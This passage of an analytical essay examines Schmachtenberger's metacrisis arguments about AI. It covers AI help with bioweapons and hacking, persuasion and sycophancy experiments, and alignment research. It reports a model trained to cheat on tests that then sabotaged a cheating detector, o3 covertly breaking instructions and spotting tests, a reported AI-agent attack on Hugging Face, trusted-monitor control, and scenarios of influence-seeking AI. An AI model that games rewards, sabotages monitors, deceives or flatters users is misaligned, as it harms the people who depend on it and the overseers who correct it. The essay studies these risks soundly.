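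So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on the whole procedure. Still, it suggests that written tests exaggerate the danger from novices. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent in 2025, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions from their own specialties. But good answers do little to help a novice who keeps contaminating the cells. The trial did not test whether AI helps trained biologists. Much stronger models have also appeared since, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of them.

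AI can also weaken the defenses against other risks. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous sequences. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, in a team led by Microsoft, reported that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of toxins so that the software missed many of them. They warned the software's makers before publishing, and an updated version caught about 97 percent of the variants most likely to work. The makers could respond this quickly only because well-meaning researchers had found the weakness first. The researchers never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

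### Evidence from computer security

AI has advanced faster in hacking, where a system can act without a person doing any physical work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and take over. In a comparison published in March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8 with the same computing budget.

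In April the Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6 with a similarly large budget. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the test probably overstates what the models could do against a well-protected company. Even so, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July showed that AI systems can threaten a real company.

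Defenders have made large gains with the same abilities. In 2025 DARPA, a research agency of the US military, held the final of a contest for programs that find and repair software flaws on their own. The finalists found 54 of the 70 flaws the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $150 per task. They also found 18 flaws the organizers had not planted. In April 2026 Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser that repaired 271 flaws Mythos Preview had found.

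An attacker can use the same discoveries. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in one part of Firefox into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks in the same kind of test. Flaws also take longer to fix than to find. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said that more than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found remained unfixed.

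Software defenders may have the advantage in the long run. They can search their code for flaws before releasing it, and each flaw they repair is one fewer for attackers to use. But many hospitals and factories run old programs for years, so attackers could do great damage before those programs are repaired. In the model's terms, d may eventually exceed a, but only after a period in which a is larger. Anthropic tried to shorten this period by giving selected companies and software maintainers access to Mythos Preview while withholding it from the public.

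### Speeding up defense

Giving defenders a head start is one application of a broader strategy called d/acc, or defensive acceleration. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed it in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants people to choose which technologies to speed up, favoring those that protect without giving anyone power over others. His examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of new diseases, rapid vaccine production and software mathematically proven to be free of certain errors.

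This is the strongest answer to Schmachtenberger's rule because it allows for both rivalry and rapid invention. The aim is to raise d without raising a. An air filter that removes germs works whether an infection is natural or deliberate, and an attacker gains almost nothing by copying it. Buterin also argues that people who can protect themselves have less reason to accept a powerful central authority in exchange for safety.

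Proponents of the metacrisis view give two replies. One is that the same rivals as before choose which technologies to develop. Armies pay for advantages over other armies, and companies develop what they can sell. Schmachtenberger says he would be optimistic about technology that served something other than the present system, but within that system he expects new inventions, on balance, to speed up the movement toward catastrophe.

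The other reply is that defensive tools can also help an attacker. A program that finds flaws in one's own software also finds them in an enemy's. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses, partly because a country that felt protected might be tempted to strike first.

The first reply is right that markets underpay for protection. A shopkeeper who installs an air filter pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to customers and everyone they might have infected. But governments have paid for such protection, even in very competitive societies. After the stench of the Thames became unbearable in the summer of 1858, Parliament funded new sewers for London, and the city had its last major cholera epidemic in 1866. Britain was then the leading industrial power, with rivals in trade and empire, and clean water did not put it at a disadvantage.

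The second reply hardly applies to air filters, applies partly to software and applies fully to missile shields. Buterin's strategy is therefore most promising against pandemics, including engineered ones. Schmachtenberger's warnings about cheap destructive power in this area are also among his most serious.

Buterin himself doubts that defensive tools would be enough against AI far more capable than people. In a January 2025 follow-up essay, he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years in an emergency. That would require rival states to accept a common restraint, which Schmachtenberger says they need but cannot easily achieve.

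## Failing sensemaking and what AI does to it

Treaties, inspections and emergency limits on computing power require many people to accept that a danger is real. Schmachtenberger believes that societies are losing the ability to reach such judgments together. He made the case in "The War on Sensemaking," a series of films from 2019 and 2020 by the media company Rebel Wisdom. The synopsis of *War on Sensemaking V* calls the growing inability to make sense of the world "an existential problem."

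The term "sensemaking" comes from the study of organizations. The consultant Dave Snowden, whom the Open University quotes, described it in 2008 as how we make sense of the world "so we can act in it." The Consilience Project applies the idea to whole societies. Its essay *Democracy and the Epistemic Commons* (2021) argues that a democracy needs widely trusted norms and institutions for turning raw information into accepted facts, and for judging forecasts and claims about causes. It calls this shared resource the epistemic commons. A second essay from the project, *Challenges to Making Sense of the 21st Century*, describes how sensemaking fails through epistemic nihilism, the feeling that nobody can really know anything, and through epistemic hubris, the certainty that one body of knowledge settles every important question.

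Failing sensemaking is wider than misinformation, which is false or misleading content. A newspaper could print only true stories about plane crashes and still leave its readers with a wrong idea of how dangerous flying is. Failing sensemaking also differs from polarization, which is the distance between people's opinions or the dislike between two political camps. People who understand a question equally well may still disagree because they want different things, and a unanimous country can be wrong. A group can also have collective intelligence, the ability to solve problems together, without its members understanding the solution. Traders who follow market prices send wheat to places where it is scarce, although none of them knows the whole market.

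### From rivalry to failed agreements

Schmachtenberger argues that rivals gain by misleading each other and the public, and that platforms gain by holding people's attention by any means. In his account, trust in shared institutions falls, and a society that cannot agree on facts then cannot make the agreements that end multipolar traps. The claim that rivals gain by misleading follows largely from game theory, while the claims about platforms, trust and agreements are empirical.

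In a September 2020 interview, transcribed in Civilization Emerging's *Ep80 Daniel Schmachtenberger on Better Sensemaking*, Schmachtenberger observes that anyone who shares information can also use it to steer the listener. This gives speakers a motive to mislead when they want something different from the listener and the listener cannot easily check what they say. But in 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that a biased adviser can still pass on useful information to a listener who knows about the bias, provided their interests are not too far apart. A seller who wants repeat customers has a further reason to be accurate.

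Platforms such as Facebook sell advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer. Their algorithms use clicks, shares and mouse movements to learn what keeps each person scrolling. Schmachtenberger thinks this is mostly material that frightens or angers people or confirms what they already believe. It can divide the public without anyone at the company intending it. He says a Trump supporter and a Biden supporter could each scroll for ten hours without seeing one news story in common, and that hostile governments need only push each side further in the direction it already leans.

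Experiments confirm that algorithms favor angry content, but they have found small effects on opinion. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) found that Twitter's ranking showed users more anger and more hostility toward the other party than a chronological feed did. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarization did not measurably change. But when Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved hostile political posts down people's feeds on X for about ten days, feelings toward the other party warmed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. These experiments could miss slower effects on a whole society, because changing one person's feed does not change what friends, journalists and politicians see.

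Schmachtenberger says democracy cannot work without a shared base of facts. Agreements between rivals can require much less. The United States and the Soviet Union taught their citizens very different accounts of the world and still limited their missiles. Their negotiators had to agree on a few facts, such as the number of missiles at a base, and inspectors could supply those.

Distrust within a country does seem to be harmful. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2022) compared 177 countries during the COVID pandemic and found fewer infections where people trusted their government and each other more. Well-governed countries may both earn more trust and control disease better, so the correlation does not prove that trust reduced infections. For AI, the most damaging disagreement would be about how large the danger is, since a single lab that expects a disaster to do little harm can start a race.

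### Whether sensemaking has declined

In the 2020 interview, Schmachtenberger said society was roughly at "peak bad sense-making." The Consilience Project wrote a few months later that the perceived legitimacy of the press, universities, science and elections had plummeted in the United States. On The Jim Rutt Show, Schmachtenberger said education and journalism had been eroding across the West for decades. None of these sources includes a measure of sensemaking or a year when its decline began.

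Trust is the easiest part to check. In 1964, 77 percent of Americans told pollsters they trusted the federal government most of the time. By 1980 only about a quarter did, and recent figures are around 20 percent, so most of the fall came before the web existed. Trust in the news media fell later, from 72 percent in 1976 to 28 percent in 2025, according to Gallup. The pattern abroad is mixed. Viktor Valgarðsson and colleagues (2025) found that trust in parliaments had fallen across democracies since 1990, while trust in the police had risen. Levi Boxell and colleagues studied 12 rich democracies over four decades and found that, although all of them had the internet, hostility between parties had grown fastest in the United States and had fallen in several other countries, including Germany and Sweden.

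A society with high trust can also make serious mistakes. In August 1964, near the peak of Americans' trust in their government, Congress authorized military force in Vietnam with only two votes against, partly in response to a reported attack on American ships that almost certainly never happened. Schmachtenberger concedes that the three television networks of that period distorted the news, but thinks they at least gave people the same information to argue about. Sharing information makes argument easier, but it also lets one mistake mislead nearly everyone. Some of the later distrust was a reasonable response to such failures.

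More direct measures show little decline. Joseph Uscinski and colleagues (2022) compared polls on dozens of conspiracy theories over time and found no general increase in belief. The Pew Research Center found in 2007 that Americans knew roughly as much about current affairs as they had in 1989. Neither study covers the years when chatbots became common.

Earlier periods do not offer a better baseline. The Consilience Project admires the cafés, salons and scholarly correspondence of the Enlightenment, but most adults then could not take part in them or vote. In 1807 Thomas Jefferson complained that "Nothing can now be believed which is seen in a newspaper." In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, the researcher Alicia Wanless compares 2025 with 1625 and warns that attempts to control information often do more harm than good.

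A more defensible version of the claim is that sensemaking has fallen behind what people need from it. In *Challenges to Making Sense of the 21st Century*, the Consilience Project argues that voters now have to judge matters that no one can see or fully explain, such as the chemistry of the oceans or the storage of nuclear waste for up to a million years. Even if people know as much as their grandparents did, they may know too little for the decisions they face. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the gap, and it matters less where people can rely on experts. A patient can benefit from a vaccine without understanding virology if they choose a trustworthy source of advice. A survey of 68 countries published in 2025 found that most people had fairly high trust in scientists.

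### Experiments on persuasion

If rivals gain by misleading people, a machine that persuades better than people do should make the problem worse. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 AI models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

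An AI told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values worked less well. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. This casts doubt on the common fear of psychological targeting, although the profiles used contained far less information than social media companies have about their users. A model's size mattered less than its training. Hackenburg and colleagues built a system that predicted how persuasive possible replies would be, and used it to choose the replies of a small, freely available model. This raised the model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Limits on the largest companies' models would therefore not stop others from using persuasive AI.

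The most persuasive systems were also less accurate. Of 466,769 fact-checked claims, 81 percent were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, against 78 percent with other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by 15.9 points. Those conversations contained 22 checkable claims on average, about 30 percent of them inaccurate. The errors look like a by-product of making many claims quickly. Lies did not seem to cause the persuasive effect, since telling one model to invent facts made it somewhat less accurate and no more persuasive.

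In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then tested AI against human persuaders. The four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a human. The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chose the issues, and were paid for about eight hours of preparation.

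| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practiced against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place, but they matched its persuasiveness only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version made 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also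 poor judges of accuracy, since their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims.

In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased donations by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity increased them by less than 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared. Opinions about candidates seem harder to move than opinions about policies. Before the 2024 US election, Hause Lin and colleagues found that an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters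 about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale.

These results fit Schmachtenberger's account of rivalry. If one campaign uses AI to talk to voters, its opponent has reason to do the same. Their efforts may then largely cancel out, but neither side could stop alone without losing ground, and voters would have far more claims to check. Voters could also end up better informed if the claims are accurate, and in the 2026 experiments some models were more accurate than the human persuaders. The audience did little to reward accuracy, so the pressure for it would have to come from developers, campaigns or the law.

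### Private realities

A chatbot that agrees with its users can also draw them away from shared facts. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In their experiments, a flattering chatbot made participants more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated the flattering version more highly and were more willing to use it again. A company that competes for users therefore has reason to keep some of the flattery, much as a social media platform has reason to keep the outrage.

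Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, worry that chatbots could split the public into "dyadic bubbles," each consisting of one person and an AI with their own standards of truth. They compare this to how religious communities make invisible beings feel real. Believers usually need months or years of practice, because at first they have to imagine both sides of the conversation. A chatbot supplies the other side immediately, and there is no congregation or pastor who might notice that something is wrong. In the worst cases, chatbots have encouraged or even suggested delusions, and some users have been hospitalized or died.

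Pollak and colleagues regard these cases as the visible extreme of a much wider change in how people form beliefs. This is a hypothesis, and they don't estimate how common the milder forms are. They mention a possible natural experiment from April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, but note that nobody has yet measured how many people it affected. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or more than half a million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. But many people develop psychosis without using a chatbot, so the estimate cannot show how often ChatGPT was a cause.

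### AI as an aid to agreement

The ability to produce relevant facts quickly can also correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged 127 true, one misleading and none false. The result surprised many psychologists, who had thought conspiracy theories met emotional needs that evidence could not address.

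Later work confirmed the effect but showed that it also works in reverse. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the dialogues reduced belief even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. In 2026 Costello and colleagues asked GPT-4o to argue either for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The model was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it, and OpenAI's safeguards did little to prevent this. Telling the model to use only accurate information, however, made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Such a rule would hinder people who argue for falsehoods more than people who argue against them, but someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory has no reason to adopt it.

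Correcting beliefs may not be enough if people have also lost the habit of deliberating together. An essay in the Hastings Center's *Democracy in Crisis* describes this loss as a greater threat to democracy than public ignorance. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator designed to help groups deliberate, named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote down an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them and put forward the one most likely to win broad support. Members criticized that statement, and the system revised it.

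Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Agreement within the groups rose by about 8 percentage points, and the revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms. A further test with a demographically representative group of Britons had similar results. But the participants never talked to each other, the system did not check facts, and a statement that everyone likes may be vague or wrong. The participants also had nothing at stake, whereas an oil company and a coastal town would still have opposing interests even if they agreed on what the problem was. No independent team seems to have repeated the full experiment.

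### Whether the fears are overblown

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. AI makes false content easier to produce, but the internet already had more of it than anyone could read, and its influence is limited because few people want it. Jennifer Allen and colleagues had estimated in 2020 that fake news made up only 0.15 percent of what Americans read and watched in a day. AI can also make fakes more realistic, but a misleading caption on a real photograph often works just as well. AI can tailor messages to their audience too, but people mostly ignore political advertising, whether or not it is targeted at them.

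Evidence from the 2024 elections supported the sceptics. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI from that year and found that half were not meant to deceive. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections. These counts leave out private conversations and fakes that nobody detected. Simon and Altay reviewed the evidence again in 2025 and still saw no reason to panic.

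The sceptics also warn that too much alarm can do damage. Suppose that out of 1,000 news items, 950 are true and 50 are false, and that people believe 60 percent of the true ones and 30 percent of the false ones. They wrongly believe 15 items and wrongly reject 380. Persuading them never to believe a false item would prevent 15 errors, while raising their belief in true items by 2 percentage points would prevent 19. Alberto Acerbi, Altay and Mercier made this point with a similar model in 2022. The point counts against some of Schmachtenberger's rhetoric. In Rebel Wisdom's *War on Sensemaking*, he calls the news "mostly propaganda." A sympathetic blog post, Conversational Leadership's *What can we trust?*, takes the talk's central message to be that we cannot trust any of the information around us. Listeners who believed this would be closer to the epistemic nihilism that the Consilience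 Project deplores.

The persuasion experiments weaken the sceptics' argument about tailored messages, because a conversation changes minds far more than an advertisement does. They do not address the argument about demand, because people in the 2026 experiments were paid to have conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that this attention is hard to get elsewhere. Campaigns and covert influence operations have reportedly begun to use AI for two-way text conversations, but people can easily ignore a message from a stranger.

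Ordinary chatbots do not have this problem, because hundreds of millions of people choose to consult them every week. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that using them increased political knowledge as much as searching the web did. But because so many people consult chatbots, whoever controls the answers has unusual influence. In May 2025, answers from xAI's chatbot Grok began to mention a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when users had asked about baseball. The company blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions.

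## Whether a competitive society can build aligned AI

One unauthorized change to Grok's instructions altered its answers to people around the world, so it matters whose goals an AI serves. In a 2023 conversation with Hagens, this question of whose goals AI serves led Schmachtenberger to his most ambitious claim about AI, that companies and rival states cannot build general AI safely. If he is right, alignment research in today's laboratories will fail, however good it is, until the society around them changes.

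### The argument

In Schmachtenberger's account, an AI pursues whatever objective its programmers give it, and the programmers work for an organization with its own goals. A public company aims for profit, an army for national security, and a university for progress in its field. These goals are all narrower than "the thriving of all life in perpetuity." A system that is very good at reaching a narrow goal damages what the goal leaves out, and the damage grows with the system's power. Companies are under pressure to deliver quarterly profits, and governments face pressure from voters and rivals. He concludes that nobody can safely build increasingly general AI inside capitalism or a system of competing nation-states.

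He says only that a group that did want all life to thrive could "possibly" build an aligned system, because it would at least have no incentive to build anything else. In his view, then, the right goal is necessary but may not be enough.

The argument depends on a distinction between intelligence and wisdom. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and wisdom as the ability to judge which goals are worth achieving, given everything they might affect. He thinks wisdom always involves restraint. Pursuing any one value to the limit "can end up looking like evil," he says, because each value needs others to correct it. Someone who valued only truthfulness would tell the Nazis where Jews were hiding, and someone who valued only kindness would never tell an addict the truth.

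He makes the same point about statistics. War and addiction can both raise GDP, so GDP is a bad goal for a very powerful AI. Adding measures of inequality and carbon emissions would help, but even a list of a hundred measures would omit something that matters. He defines wisdom as the difference between what would best optimize the known measures and what one should actually do. We can use this definition to see where wisdom is needed but not to recognize it, since a president who ignores the statistics on a hunch also departs from the optimum and may be acting foolishly.

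Schmachtenberger thinks the market already optimizes without wisdom, because it pays some people to find new ways of turning the world into dollars and others to exploit them. In this sense, he thinks companies and states already form a superintelligence that runs on human brains.

### Builders and their systems

Developers shape a modern AI system's goals by rewarding behavior in training rather than writing the goals in line by line, and the system may learn a goal they did not intend. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published an experiment in which an AI learned to play a video game with a coin at the far end of every level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end. The reward had been correct, but the AI had learned a different goal that earned the same reward in training.

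A small error in the reward can also be enough to misalign an agent. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a formal example in which an agent passes through a useful intermediate state on the way to a valuable one. The valuable state gives a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the designer also rewards the intermediate state, even with only M/20, the agent gets the most reward on average by staying there forever. A well-intentioned designer could make this mistake because the intermediate state is useful.

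Similar failures in large models can lead to wider misbehavior. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned full marks. The model learned to cheat and also began to do harmful things that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with a program to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the program 12 percent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks prevented most of the wider misbehavior.

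Even a builder devoted to all life could produce a misaligned system. Schmachtenberger treats an AI with goals of its own as a separate risk, and his argument about builders does not address that risk.

Builders with narrow goals may also try to give a system broader ones. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which describes the character it wants them to have. Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. A company can have commercial reasons for this, since customers may prefer an assistant they can trust. Publishing a constitution doesn't show that the training works. In the document, Anthropic also concedes part of Schmachtenberger's case, saying that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with "more caution, less commercial pressure."

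The better alignment works, the more closely a system will serve whoever controls it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that people with a near-monopoly on aligned general AI could use it to take control of everyone else, perhaps by manipulating the public into accepting them as leaders. Progress on alignment would therefore increase the danger from AI's owners, even as it reduced the danger from the AI itself, so Schmachtenberger is right to ask who builds AI and why. Jonah Wilberg asks a related question, "Alignment to what?", in the slides for his talk *Metacrisis and AI governance* (2025), and argues that neither obedience to one person nor conformity with present norms and institutions ensures a good outcome.

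### What a goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) offers a mathematical counterpart to Schmachtenberger's claim that narrow goals destroy what they omit. It describes a world with L attributes that a person values. The person always prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The person gives a robot a goal that mentions only J of the attributes, fewer than L, and the robot keeps changing the world to score higher on that goal.

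Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value of the site is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the model caps the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers give the robot a goal that includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, and that no amount can fall below zero.

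| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Robot's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the robot does good because the site had too little revenue and engagement, but after the best point it does harm. In the last step, it raises its own score by only 0.14 points but removes the last 2 units of diversity and well-being.

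Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. The harm depends on how low that level is. In the example it is zero, and the site ends up only about 2 points worse off than it began. In their main theorem, they prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two further conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough to outweigh the gains.

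This supports Schmachtenberger's warning about lists of measures, but only if the list never changes, the robot never stops, and no amount of what the list mentions is ever enough. Real companies seldom come close to meeting these conditions, because they run short of money, employees object, customers leave and courts intervene. A far more capable AI might meet fewer obstacles, so the theorem describes the danger he foresees better than it describes the present economy.

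The same paper offers two solutions. One is to stop the robot from changing anything its goal does not mention, so that every gain on its score is a real gain. This is hard because nobody can list everything that must stay the same. The other is to let people revise the goal, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. Each time, they tell it to increase whatever they would currently benefit most from having more of. Each step then improves the world, provided the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than people can react. In the example, the designers would stop the robot at 5 units each and keep the full value of 20. If people use both methods, a goal that names only two attributes at a time eventually leads to the best possible state.

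A short list can therefore be enough if people can keep changing it. The AI itself does not need the wisdom that Schmachtenberger asks for, as long as people can notice what a goal has missed and can still correct it. Competition threatens this arrangement because it gives developers a reason to let systems act faster than anyone can check them. This concern is narrower than his, but it gives regulators something specific to require, such as human approval before a system takes irreversible steps.

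### Whether any institution could qualify

Even if narrow goals are dangerous, Schmachtenberger's conclusion follows only if nobody outside the company can restrain it. Airlines compete hard for profit, yet flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the risk of death per passenger boarding worldwide had fallen from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Strict regulation, independent accident investigations and passengers' fear of crashing gave airlines reason to make flying safer.

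The Boeing 737 Max shows how competition can weaken such a system. Boeing was under pressure to match a new Airbus, and the American regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing's employees. Two crashes killed 346 people before authorities grounded the plane. Investigators could learn from the crashes and engineers could change the design, so aviation is an encouraging precedent for the lesser failures of AI. It is a weak precedent for the worst failures, because a general AI that escaped control might not leave anyone a second chance.

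Taken literally, the standard of "all life in perpetuity" would forbid the campaign to eradicate Guinea worm. The interests of living things conflict, so a group claiming to act for all of them would still have to choose between them. Neither an existing institution nor a reformed civilization could meet the literal standard, so if safe AI requires it, nobody should ever build general AI.

Schmachtenberger also offers a looser reading when he says people should try to serve the whole with "the humility that knows you will never do it properly." On this reading, builders can approach the ideal to different degrees. A company with strong legal duties and outside inspectors might come close enough, and his argument would then show only that competition makes aligned AI harder to build.

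A reader raised a similar objection to Wilberg's talk *Metacrisis and AI governance*, which describes civilization as a misaligned system. In a forum discussion of the same title, the reader wrote that this description assumes a standard of proper alignment, and asked whether history offers any examples. Wilberg himself had doubts about the word "civilization" and used "global system" in the written version, but calling the global system misaligned assumes the same standard. People can recognize famine or a ruined river as a failure without a picture of the perfect society, but deciding what an AI should aim for takes more than recognizing failures.

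### The case for treating AI as a separate problem

Mainstream AI safety researchers could accept much of this criticism of companies and states and still refuse to wait for a new civilization. Reforms on the scale Schmachtenberger wants have usually taken generations. If dangerous AI arrives in ten years and the reform takes fifty, the reform gives no protection for the first forty years of danger. Many of these researchers also consider AI the largest risk, as Ord does in his estimates, and on that view removing it would gain the most time.

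AI also has unusually practical points of control that human rivalry lacks. Girish Sastry and colleagues (2024) observe that the most advanced systems need enormous numbers of specialized chips, which inspectors can count and only a few companies can make.

Technical methods have had some success too. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to consult written rules against secretly breaking instructions or hiding information. The rate of such behavior in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, though this may be partly because the model recognized that it was being tested. Another method, AI control, aims to keep people safe even if a model is misaligned, and people can use it without first agreeing on what all life requires. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested a version in which a weaker but more trusted model checks a stronger model's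 code and sends the most suspicious pieces to people.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, recommended combining several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. It counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing severe risks, though most such measures remained voluntary. It warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities until after release. The report judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, but it appeared in February, five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

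Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organizations or AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment, which is reasonable for a technical team, but somebody else has to work on the structural risks, which concern metacrisis theorists most.

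Aligned AI might help reform society. Wilberg notes that AI governance researchers are already interested in AI advisers for decision-makers and in systems designed to cooperate. Such systems might help inspectors verify a treaty or help negotiators find a compromise they had missed. Solving alignment first would then make reform easier, whereas Schmachtenberger puts reform first. But rivals would have to trust the advice, and each could also use its own AI to seek an advantage over the others.

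### Failure with many AI systems

Some AI safety researchers have described disasters that resemble the metacrisis without relying on all of its theory. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training AI on human feedback, published two such scenarios in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). In the first, AI makes society far better at pursuing what people can measure than what they want. Police forces reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing crimes, and companies raise profits by manipulating customers. People correct the worst abuses for a while, but the corrections also depend on measurements, and eventually nobody understands the whole system well enough to change its direction.

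In Christiano's second scenario, some systems learn to seek influence, because training rewards systems that seem helpful and seeming helpful is a good way to gain influence. They behave well until a war or other shock makes many of them fail at once, and people cannot regain control.

The first scenario is close to Schmachtenberger's account of metrics, but Christiano explains why AI would make the problem worse. Training by trial and error works best when feedback is quick and easy to measure. This suggests research into ways of training AI on goals that are hard to measure. The theory would be wrong if AI turned out to be as good at pursuing those goals as ones that are easy to measure.

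In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines a "production web" of companies that have automated first their management and then the rest of their work. They trade mainly with each other because automated partners are faster. Nobody can stop them without losing essential goods, and they gradually use up resources that people need but machines do not, such as drinkable water and breathable air. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it would continue even if other companies or AI systems replaced the ones involved.

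Christiano objected that the production web involves an ordinary failure of alignment. Shareholders do not want to suffocate, so AI systems that served their interests would warn them and help them change course. Critch thought that aligning each system would not be enough if the systems interacted badly. They disagreed about whether informed owners could stop the process. The owners might be in a multipolar trap, but loyal AI could help them reach an agreement. Proponents of the metacrisis view usually don't ask this question because they treat competition and bad goals as one problem.

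### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how people could lose control without an AI rebellion. It first explains why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People influence them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy. But companies and governments also need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have reason to keep people reasonably healthy and satisfied. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, and workers receive about 60 percent of national income.

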